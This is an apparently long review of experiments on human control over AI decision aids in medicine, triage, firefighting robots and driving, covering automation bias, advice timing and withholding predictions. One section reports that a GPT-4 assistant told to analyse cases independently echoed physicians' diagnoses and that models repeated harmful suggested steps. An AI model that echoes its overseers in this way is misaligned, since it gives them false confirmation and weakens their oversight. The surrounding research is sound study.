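
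The useful figure is the gap between the two rates, which is 67 points for the first operator and zero for the second. An operator who accepts everything or rejects everything also has a gap of zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses *appropriate reliance* to mean following an AI when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong, which requires a large gap.

Four planted errors are too few to judge an individual, though. Someone who overrides 4 of 16 suggestions at random will catch at least 3 of the 4 wrong ones about 2.7% of the time (49 of the 1,820 possible selections). Among 21 such people, the chance that at least one does so by chance is about 44%. Researchers should therefore compare averages across a group, or give each person many more patients.

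The same reasoning helps explain a result that seems to contradict the clinical trials. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that laypeople deciding how urgently they needed care frequently ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. This doesn't show that they had good control, because their decisions were no more accurate with ChatGPT than without it, whereas a well-performing symptom-checking app did make them more accurate. People who disregard most of a chatbot's advice will avoid its errors but also miss the advice that is correct.

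For moral decisions, researchers must also decide what counts as wrong advice. They can test normative control by planting advice that breaks the guidelines. To test moral control, they could secretly reverse one of the operator's answers to the value questions and see whether the operator takes the affected patients back from the agent. An operator who said marriage should not matter, but lets an agent move single patients out of intensive care, has less moral control than the questionnaire answers would suggest.

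Some designs try to widen the gap by helping people see which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. (Other experimenters have changed when the advice appears, or withheld it.)

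The improvement is welcome, but it may not mean that physicians had more control. They might have used a red light as a reason to re-examine the case, or they might have deferred to the light instead of the recommendation. Deliberately making some of the lights wrong would distinguish the two. If physicians then accepted bad recommendations marked green and rejected good ones marked red, they would be deferring to the lights.

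### Are planted errors too frequent or too obvious?

Planted errors may differ from those clinicians meet at work. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases and 50% of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan. Sánchez objects that the mammography error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

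An experiment in which the AI is often wrong could overstate the total harm and understate the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians would follow at work. Suppose the agent in an experiment is wrong about 50 of 100 patients and clinicians follow 40% of its wrong suggestions, which harms 20 patients. An agent in real use might be wrong about only 4 of 100. If clinicians still followed 40% of the wrong suggestions, 1.6 patients would be harmed on average. But clinicians who rarely see an error may stop checking for them, and if they followed 80%, an average of 3.2 patients would be harmed.

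Experimenters could plant errors at several rates and check whether people catch a smaller share when errors are rare. But testing low rates requires many cases. At an error rate of 5%, a participant must assess 400 patients to see 20 errors, which takes far longer than a round of 16. Starting with a run of correct suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did, is quicker but only partly solves the problem. Ten correct suggestions give people some reason to trust the system before it fails, but much less than months of reliable service would.

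Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones would make people look more in control than they are, which may have happened with the extreme doses in the sepsis experiment. If people still follow such errors, that is more worrying for practice than if they had followed realistic ones. Unusually persuasive errors would make people look less in control than they are. The emergency-call experiment largely avoids both problems because its bias lay in how the recommendations varied with race and religion, and no single call had to contain an obvious mistake.

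Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so they have to look for other signs of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

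A hospital could get closer to an answer without planting wrong suggestions. Experts who had not seen the agent's suggestions could review a random sample of patients, including those for whom staff accepted the suggestion. Comparing the experts' judgements with the agent's would show which suggestions were probably wrong, and the hospital could calculate separate override rates for the right and wrong ones.

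## Showing advice later, or not at all: two experiments with clinicians

Ratings and traffic lights add information to an AI's advice. Designers can also change when clinicians see the advice, or hide the parts most likely to mislead them. Clinicians still make every decision, as in the Dutch advice design, so they keep the same formal authority, but the AI's influence on their thinking may change.

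### Advice before or after the physician's own answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician, and each participant used this assistant to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour.

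In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the assistant and saw its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the assistant. The assistant replied with its own analysis and a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. The physician then kept or revised their answers. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

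The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, while the assistant alone scored 87%. The AI-second group's answers from before they consulted the assistant scored 75%, and the researchers used these as the baseline. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from looking at the case a second time. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points.

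AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The interval is probably too narrow, because the comparison used a t-test, apparently on individual cases, which ignores that each physician contributed several. The assistant suggested seven next steps, and physicians had to name up to three. If the difference is real, it may have arisen because AI-first physicians could choose from the assistant's list, while AI-second physicians had to give up steps they had already chosen.

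Neither score shows how much control the physicians had. Someone who copied all the assistant's answers would have scored about 87%, so the physicians could have averaged 85% whether they used careful judgement or very little.

The AI-second order makes control easier to study, because it records what the physician would have decided without the advice. After consulting the assistant, AI-second physicians improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12 (about 8% of all cases). A hospital that kept such records could find cases like those 12 and ask the physicians what had persuaded them. With the AI-first order, an investigator sees only the final answer and can't tell whether it came from the physician or the assistant.

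Everett and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that AI-first physicians *anchored* on the assistant's answer, meaning that they started from it and moved too little away. They base this suspicion partly on *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI in two workflows. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but their performance improved only slightly because they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

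Clinicians who answer first are still influenced by the AI. Participants in the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved about halfway from their initial estimates to the AI's. Physicians in both groups of the trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on a case, so we can't tell from it what would happen in a triage department with a minute for each patient. Answering first also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the AI's suggestion before deciding than when they saw it afterwards. A busy department might therefore have clinicians answer first only for the few decisions that matter most, such as who gets the last intensive care bed.

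The researchers asked physicians whether they enjoyed using the assistant and would use it at work, but not whether they felt in control. At least 96% of physicians in each group said that seeing its recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. That confidence was not always justified, because the assistant's agreement was often weaker evidence for a diagnosis than it seemed.

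### When the AI anchors on the physician

The assistant's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But AI-second physicians pasted in the case and their answers together, so the assistant had both from the start. Everett and colleagues noticed the problem in the transcripts and checked a sample from two of the six cases. They compared 29 physicians' first answers with the assistant's analyses after it received those answers, and with its analyses for AI-first physicians, when it had received only the case. The assistant's "independent" analysis included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

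Tracking requires a system to respond to the physician's *reasons*, but this assistant was partly repeating the physician's conclusions, so the fact that it followed the physician doesn't show that the physician was in control. Suppose a physician misreads the oxygen level of the woman of 74 and sends her to the ward. An agent that tracked the physician's reasons would use the correct level and recommend intensive care, whereas one that repeated the physician's answer would recommend the ward, which the physician would take as confirmation.

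When an agent echoes a physician's answers, the two agree more often, but their agreement is a less reliable sign that they are right. Suppose a physician chooses correctly between two placements 70% of the time and an agent does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 62% of patients, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If the agent instead copies the physician's answer for half of all patients, they agree on 81% of patients but are right in only 78% of those cases.

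Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how an expert's reasoning changed the diagnoses listed by 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases. Adding the expert's reasoning made the correct diagnosis appear in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because the expert's own list contained it. Adding reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made it appear 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, and there was almost no drop for Gemini 3 Pro.

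The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and had experts rate the harm each could do. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that could lead to death. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%. Telling a model that the clinician was uncertain also helped in the three models where the researchers tried it.

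A more direct remedy is to have the agent assess the patient before it receives the physician's answer, and to hide its assessment until the physician has answered. Neither could then influence the other's first assessment, and the agent could still compare the two afterwards.

### How an AI withholds its advice

Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong is known as *selective prediction*. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, give a simple version for software that looks for animals in wildlife photographs. The software gives each photograph a score *m* between 0 and 1, where a high score means it probably contains an animal. It withholds its answer and asks a person if

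θ₁ ≤ *m* ≤ θ₂

The two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, mark the range in which the software is less likely to be right than a person. Designers try many pairs on photographs with known answers. They keep the pair that makes the person and software most accurate together, without sending people more than a set share of the photographs. Bondi and colleagues chose thresholds that withheld about 1% of answers. The software was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on.

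This method catches errors only when the score is in the uncertain range, so people still see the model's confident errors. Designers also usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people who receive no advice will decide as they would have if the AI had never existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were hospital physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

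The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has a standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. An AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100.

To study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the withholding method, the researchers used the known diagnoses, rather than the AI's uncertainty, to choose which predictions to withhold. Only about 10% of the 28 predictions they withheld were right, compared with about 91% of the other 107. A real system would seldom separate good predictions from bad ones so well.

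Every clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 saw the good predictions, but each of the 28 bad predictions was replaced with a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message did not mean the AI had predicted that the condition was absent.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
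|---|---|---|---|
| *Conditions with good predictions* | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| *Conditions with bad predictions* | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians' accuracy rose when they saw good predictions and fell when they saw bad ones. Withholding the bad predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. If we weight the two kinds of prediction by how common they were, clinicians made about 73% of decisions correctly without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. Based on accuracy alone, a hospital with such a system should withhold the bad predictions.

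### Why clinicians missed more cases

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. A wrong prediction for a patient with pneumonia is usually that pneumonia is unlikely, which would explain missed treatments when clinicians see it, but not when the AI gives no opinion. Clinicians may have read "defers to you" as "unlikely", even though they had confirmed that it did not mean that.

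Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation and one other. A clinician who sees a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may find heart failure easier to call to mind, and so judge it the more likely cause. Both explanations depend on the AI withholding only part of its advice.

That may be why Bondi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 198 members of the public. Their participants answered only one question per photograph, so no other prediction could distract them from it. They were right about 61.9% of difficult photographs when told only that the software had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing about its output. The researchers think the message may have prompted people to concentrate harder.

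The increase in missed treatments is less firmly established than the title of Jabbour and colleagues' paper suggests. The comparison was with the three cases without AI, which always came first, so tiredness or carelessness later in the survey could have contributed. The researchers had registered accuracy of *diagnosis* in advance as their primary outcome, and withholding bad predictions restored it almost completely (63% without AI, 53% with bad predictions shown and 62% with them withheld). Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

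Experience with such tools may make a difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used them in practice and by 2 among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Jabbour and colleagues studied treatment, but the same two errors occur in triage. In *under-triage*, a patient gets less urgent or less intensive care than they need, and in *over-triage* they get more. Under-triage is already common without AI. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (2023), Sax, Warton and colleagues estimated that staff assigned the wrong urgency in about a third of 5.3 million US emergency visits. The triage scale identified only 66% of critically ill patients.

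Under-triage usually does more harm than over-triage. *Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care* compared under-triaged and over-triaged surgical patients with others at similar risk. Among under-triaged patients, 1.5% died in hospital, against 0.7% of their comparison group. Over-triage mainly meant longer stays in intensive care and higher costs, typically $16,200 instead of $14,100. Official targets reflect this difference. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the American College of Surgeons wants trauma services to under-triage at most 5% of patients but suggests that up to 35% over-triage may be acceptable. The Dutch Health Care Institute's limit for under-triage is 10%.

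Accuracy counts missed treatments and unneeded ones equally, so it can make withholding predictions look better than it is. With 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who don't, all with bad predictions, clinicians would make 71 errors without AI, 96 with the predictions shown and 83 with them withheld, by the rates in the table. Withholding prevents 13 of the 25 errors that showing the predictions adds, or about half. But if a missed treatment does five times as much harm as an unneeded one, the totals become 195, 260 and 251 units of harm, and withholding prevents only 9 of the 65 extra units, or about 14%.

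The weight of five is invented, and the right weight depends on how full the hospital is. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* describes professional guidance that prefers over-triage to under-triage, but warns that heavy over-triage can do harm when demand overwhelms the service. When beds are as scarce as in the Dutch simulation, over-triaging one patient can lead to under-triaging another.

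Setting the thresholds for withholding advice is a moral choice as well as a technical one. Bondi and colleagues gave equal weight to finding animals and to recognising empty photographs, which is reasonable for wildlife. If a supplier used equal weights in a triage agent, it would be deciding how many missed patients a hospital should accept in exchange for fewer unnecessary admissions. The people responsible for the hospital's priorities should make that decision and be able to revise it when beds run short.

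### Who decides what the clinician may know?

When a designer hides a recommendation, the physician loses the chance to assess it and override it if it is bad. Hiding it may still be justified, because seeing a prediction can make people's decisions less accurate. When Bondi and colleagues told people that the software had deferred but also showed them its uncertain prediction, accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 59%. A designer who cares only about accuracy will therefore hide the prediction.

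Whether this reduces the clinician's control depends largely on who made the rule. If physicians agree beforehand not to see estimates that are little better than guesses, the filter applies their decision, much as written instructions do in the autonomous design. If a supplier sets the filter without telling them how it works, the supplier shapes their decisions while they remain responsible for the results. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment knew when the AI had withheld a prediction, but they had no say in the rule and could not choose to see it.

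Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they do see. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people online a series of financial decisions with an AI adviser. They told some participants that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, but they chose at random which two decisions it would skip. Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, 53.3% later switched to the AI's recommendation after it had skipped decisions, compared with 38.2% when it had advised every time. Among the others, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

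The self-rated experts thus became more willing to follow an adviser whose silences carried no information. Part of the difference may have arisen because the comparison group received recommendations in place of the two silences. Those recommendations could contradict a good choice, which might have annoyed the experts. Either way, a hospital that introduces selective advice should check whether its staff become less critical of the advice they still receive.

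In triage, withholding estimates could also affect some patients more than others. Suppose an agent has data on few patients over 70, so it often withholds its estimate of their survival in intensive care but still shows the one for the ward. Physicians who respond as Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did might then consider intensive care less often for these patients. A search for biased recommendations would miss this, because the agent would never have recommended against intensive care. To detect it, a hospital would have to compare how often older and younger patients with similar needs get an intensive care bed when the agent withholds that estimate.

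Requiring physicians to consider every option may not be enough, because the survey already asked clinicians to rate all three conditions, including those the AI had left blank. The message could instead explain why the AI gave no estimate, for example that the agent has data on too few patients of this age to estimate her chances in intensive care. The system could also let the physician reveal the hidden estimate after recording a decision. There is little evidence for either idea yet. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians completed an online survey at their own pace, and the researchers asked them how difficult each case was but not how much control they felt they had. A physician with a queue of patients may have no time to read a reason or reopen a decision, and may act on whichever estimates are on the screen.

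## Who gets the moral decisions: experiments with a firefighting robot

An agent that withholds its advice leaves the decision to a clinician because the agent is likely to be wrong. An agent could also hand over a decision it could make competently because the decision is morally sensitive, and the divided design in triage relies on this second kind of handover. The most detailed attempt to build an agent that recognises morally sensitive decisions, and to test how people respond to it, comes from firefighting.

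The Rotterdam fire brigade already sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for people. Firefighters steer them by remote control and use the robots' cameras and sensors to decide whether to keep searching for victims or contain the fire, and whether to send a colleague in for someone who is badly injured. As in triage, victims compete for help and time is short, because a team that rescues one person leaves others waiting in a building that may collapse. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, lists search and rescue alongside mass-casualty triage among the tasks proposed for drone swarms, and warns that needs that are hard to measure will be left out if only people the system can detect become eligible for rescue. The parallel with triage isn't perfect, since a rescue can also kill the rescuer, so fire crews weigh victims against colleagues as well as against each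 other.

### How five experts would measure control

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, published in 2024, considers a robot that passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator and makes the rest itself, though the operator can step in at any time. The researchers held one online discussion of about 90 minutes, in which they presented five experts on meaningful human control with six deliberately provocative statements about how to measure it. Nobody operated a robot in the study, so the results are informed opinions about measurement rather than evidence of how operators behave.

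The discussion focused on cases where the robot wrongly treats a sensitive decision as routine and keeps it. A case is a *hit* if the operator takes the decision back and a *miss* otherwise, and the hit rate is the share of these cases that are hits. Two of the five experts thought needless interventions mattered much less than misses, because an operator who steps in unnecessarily is still paying attention and accepting responsibility. All five considered misses caused by overload a sign that control was lacking.

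Most of the experts also said that outcomes neither prove nor disprove control, since someone fully in control can still make a mistake. They recommended looking at many situations and finding out why an operator missed something.

For an overall score, the researchers borrowed the *cascade approach* from work on automated driving. It rates several aspects of control, such as the operator's involvement and understanding of the robot, and uses the lowest rating as the result. The drawback is that this score doesn't show how many aspects are weak. In the paper's example, an overloaded operator scores 0 and an inexperienced one scores 2, even though the first has only one weakness to fix and the second has three. The experts wanted to see the separate ratings for this reason, and they opposed setting a pass mark.

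### Predicting which decisions are morally sensitive

The same researchers then built the agent and tested it with 72 people. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, describe a simulated office fire with four kinds of decision:

- whether to continue searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire or evacuate first when the robot finds mildly injured victims in a burning office
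- whether to send firefighters in to locate the source of the fire
- whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim

Expert firefighters named the features that matter most in each case. A survey of 54 people then produced 1,153 ratings of moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. From these, the researchers derived a linear regression for each kind of decision, which is a formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature. For rescuing a critically injured victim, the formula is:

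moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

The researchers also asked how comfortable people would be with an agent making each decision. People went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of about 4.2, so the researchers chose one threshold below that point and one above it. The less autonomous agent hands a decision to the operator if the decision's sensitivity exceeds 3.5, and the more autonomous agent does so only above 5.0.

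Suppose a victim lies far from the source of the fire, the temperature is above the safety threshold and the building has 40 minutes left. The score is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47, so the two agents treat the same victim differently:

| Minutes left | Temperature | Sensitivity | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Above threshold | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
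| 25 | Above threshold | 5.22 | Hands over | Hands over |
| 40 | Below threshold | 2.56 | Decides | Decides |

This formula rates the situation itself, so it avoids the main problem with the handover rule in the 2025 triage experiment. That rule returned fewer cases to operators with strong values.

However, every ten minutes that pass add half a point, so the agent is most likely to hand over a rescue decision when the least time remains. When the temperature is high and the fire source is distant, the more autonomous agent keeps the decision until about 29 minutes are left. The operator then has to make the hardest version of the decision with the least time to think, and risks ending up in a moral crumple zone.

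The formula also includes nothing about the victim except their distance from the fire. The simulation shows older and younger men and women, but the victim's age and sex don't change the agent's score. The score mainly measures how dangerous the building is. A triage agent would need different features, such as whether two patients need the same bed, and new ratings to go with them.

The formulas are less solid than the number of ratings suggests. The survey described two versions of each of the four situations, so 54 people could have given at most 432 direct ratings. The rest presumably came from a follow-up question, which asked people what would have to change for them to rate the situation much higher or lower. Both versions of the rescue situation put the building 30 minutes from collapse, so the effect of time in that formula seems to rest entirely on situations people imagined. With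 100 minutes left and a low temperature, the formula gives a sensitivity of −0.44, which is below the bottom of the scale.

### What 72 people did with the two agents

Participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34. Each did two rescues of up to 15 minutes, one with each agent, and could reverse any allocation by taking a decision back or giving one to the agent. The researchers balanced the order of the agents and of the two buildings, so practice or an easier building is unlikely to explain a difference between the agents.

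Each participant also belonged to one of three groups, which received different explanations of the allocations. All three groups saw the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity, and one group saw nothing more. Another also saw *feature contributions*, a picture of how much each feature had raised or lowered the sensitivity score. The third also saw *potential consequences*, the good and bad results each option might have.

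The table compares the two agents. The researchers ranked all 144 rescues from lowest to highest agreement, so if the choice of agent made no difference, each agent's average rank would be 72.5.

| | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Allocations left unchanged (average rank) | 87.3 | 57.7 |
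| Agreement reported afterwards (average rank) | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| Meaningful human control score | 50.6% | 46.9% |

The differences in trust, agreement and control were all statistically significant, but the evidence was stronger for unchanged allocations (*p* < 0.0001) than for control, where the result only just met the usual standard (*p* < 0.05).

Participants whose explanations showed potential consequences left fewer allocations unchanged than those who saw feature contributions or no extra information (average ranks of 59.0, 78.1 and 80.3, respectively). They mostly intervened by taking decisions back. However, the effect was small, with an association of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the type of explanation and how people intervened.

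Verhagen and colleagues registered eight hypotheses before the experiment, and only two held fully: people had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent and scored higher on control over it. Two others held in part. The researchers expected explanations of consequences to reduce agreement with the more autonomous agent, but they reduced agreement with both agents, and only in people's actions, not in their questionnaire answers. The researchers also expected people who saw these explanations to agree less with the more autonomous agent than with the less autonomous one. They did, but so did people who saw other explanations.

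The remaining four predictions failed. Participants did not trust the less autonomous agent's abilities more. Explaining consequences did not reduce trust in the more autonomous agent's abilities or morals, and did not raise the control score. So people who saw consequences took back more decisions, even though they apparently trusted the agents as much as the other groups did. A hospital that monitored only staff trust in an agent could miss a change like this.

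The evidence that people prefer more involvement is limited. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, although one gave them nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either agent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time.

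### What the control score measures

The control score is the lowest of five parts, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control participants felt they had, based on seven statements adapted from the earlier triage interviews
- how well they knew the situation, tested with questions during pauses
- how well they understood the agent, also tested during pauses
- how often they responded correctly to its allocations
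- how responsible they held themselves and the agent for bad outcomes

Understanding of the agent was the lowest part in 39% of cases, so it determined the score more often than any other part. Some of the questions used to measure it were about when the agent would hand over a decision, which is clearly relevant to control. Others were about which victim the agent had found in a particular office, which tests memory more than understanding. Participants answered eight of these questions per rescue, so one correct answer was worth 12.5 points, more than the entire 3.7-point difference between the two agents.

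The part of the score for correct responses favours the less autonomous agent by design. That agent hands over every decision above 3.5, so a participant who never intervenes gets full marks. With the more autonomous agent, the same participant loses marks for not taking back decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. This part determined the score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and 1% with the less autonomous one. Some of the difference in control may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than what participants did.

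The statements about felt control are probably biased in the opposite direction because people who have less to do can score higher on them, as they could in the triage experiment. The combined score doesn't show how far these two biases cancel out, which is a good reason to report the parts separately, as the five experts had advised.

The scoring also counts needless interventions as errors, contrary to the experts' advice. Someone who takes back every decision to be safe would lose marks, although two of the experts thought this hardly mattered for control.

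### Control or discomfort?

Taking a decision back is an attractive measure of control because it is observed behaviour rather than self-report. But an operator may do it either because they recognise that the decision needs human judgement or because they feel uneasy about letting a machine decide, whatever the machine was going to do.

Some of the evidence suggests that participants used judgement when they took decisions back. With the more autonomous agent, participants who saw consequences took back a larger share of decisions once sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups took back about the same share at every level. General unease about machines would not produce that pattern. The pattern is tentative, though, because each percentage is based on an average of 25 decisions, and sometimes on only 12. The researchers also interviewed 22 participants. Five of those who saw consequences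 gave human control or responsibility as a reason for taking decisions back, and nobody without extra information did.

The experiment can't separate judgement from discomfort because it uses discomfort to define correct judgement. Taking back a decision counts as correct at a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, the point at which people in the survey became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. A participant who acts purely on discomfort will therefore tend to appear to exercise good control. One participant explained taking a decision back by saying that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". That principle is defensible, but a person can apply it without looking at what the agent plans to do.

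The potential consequences may have changed people's behaviour because they gave new information about what could happen to victims and firefighters, whereas feature contributions explained why the agent rated a decision as sensitive. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, so they chose which dangers participants would think about. In triage, a designer who listed the risks of a ward bed but not the risk of using up the last intensive care bed could push physicians towards intensive care without recommending it.

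Participants looked at this information, or at least responded to it, whereas many of the health professionals left written explanations unread. The information appeared as pictures with each allocation, and participants made about one decision a minute.

Even so, few people intervened. With the more autonomous agent, participants took back an average of only 27% of the decisions at or above 4.2, all of which a person should have made by the researchers' own standard. Some participants may have trusted the agent, and others may have been too busy or not have noticed. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that designers should involve people more from the start, which seems right if the operator would otherwise have to catch the agent's mistakes in allocating decisions.

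We also don't know whether taking decisions back helped anyone. The share of victims rescued did not differ between the agents or the explanations, but most participants rescued everybody, leaving little room for a difference. Firefighters turned back whenever a participant sent them into conditions that were too dangerous, so a reckless decision could not kill them. Both agents also followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible, which gave participants few bad decisions to correct.

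Taking a decision back from a machine can be worthwhile even if the result stays the same, because somebody can then answer for it. But people who feel more responsible don't always get better results. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. They could choose from one, two, four or all six possible actions, after an AI had ruled out any others as unsafe. People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the rest, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Accuracy and felt responsibility didn't differ between people with two, four and six options. Everyone could also reject all the available actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

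The last situation ended in a crash whichever action people chose. Those with several options still felt more responsible for the crash, though none of the options would have prevented it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without giving them real influence. A triage screen that let a physician choose between two equally unsuitable placements would offer such a pseudo-choice.

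When operators take a decision back from the agent, researchers could record what it would have done. If operators usually chose the same action, taking the decision back changed who was responsible but not what happened. If they chose differently, experts could judge whose choice was better. Researchers could also include some decisions in which the agent's plan is clearly wrong and compare them with equally sensitive ones in which its plan is sound. If people take decisions back only because they are uncomfortable, they would do so equally often in both cases.

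### From the simulation to a physical robot

Verhagen's Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), reprints the experiment and describes a later system for a small wheeled robot. The robot proposes three places to go next, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there by itself. The operator also marks doors, obstacles and victims on a map.

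Four people tried this system and ordinary remote control in a mock-up built from moving boxes, with waste bins as victims and a blurred camera image to imitate smoke. With the new system, they typically crashed less (a median of 0.5 times, compared with 3 with remote control), but explored 37.5% of the rooms instead of 87.5% and found 33% of the victims instead of 75%. All four still said they had more control, or found control easier, with the new system. Two complained that they could choose only from the robot's three suggestions.

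Another 26 people watched recordings and thought remote control was less work and easier to use. An expert in firefighting robots saw the same recordings and preferred the new system, but wanted the option of taking over completely. Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor way for non-experts to judge this kind of teamwork, because steering a robot looks easier than it is. The sample of four is too small to show which system a brigade should use.

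Verhagen acknowledges in the dissertation that these studies relied mainly on laypeople, simplified agents and single sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, and always paired one person with one agent. Real incidents and emergency departments involve several people, who may disagree about who should take a decision back from the agent. Verhagen still clearly opposes robots that decide for themselves whom to rescue, and recommends leaving moral decisions to people.

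That recommendation requires somebody to identify all the moral decisions, and the simulation left one out. The order of the search affects which victims the team finds before time runs out, but both agents searched the nearest unexplored office first without asking the participant. The expert who watched the recordings raised a related choice, saying that on some missions a crew might leave the victims it has found until it has mapped the whole building. The later robot ranks possible destinations by rules that favour places close to doors and victims, so a brigade that wanted to map first would have to change those rules before the robot went in.

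## Felt control compared with behaviour: a driving simulator study

The firefighting experiment combined felt control and observed behaviour into one score, so it can't show whether people who reported more control also behaved differently. The pandemic triage experiment can't show this either, because Van den Bosch and colleagues measured subjective control only through participants' own ratings.

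In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' reports and behaviour separately and tested whether the two were related. They studied partial driving automation, in which the car steers itself but the driver must supervise it and remains legally responsible. A physician who answers for an agent's placements is in much the same position. Some earlier research on such cars, including *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (2025), relied on interviews with Tesla users, which show what drivers remember and believe but not what they did at the wheel.

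### The simulated drives

The 24 participants were students and researchers in Delft, aged 23 to 36. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. Each drive lasted about 100 seconds, on a country road at a fixed 50 km/h. Drivers had no pedals and had to steer around slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

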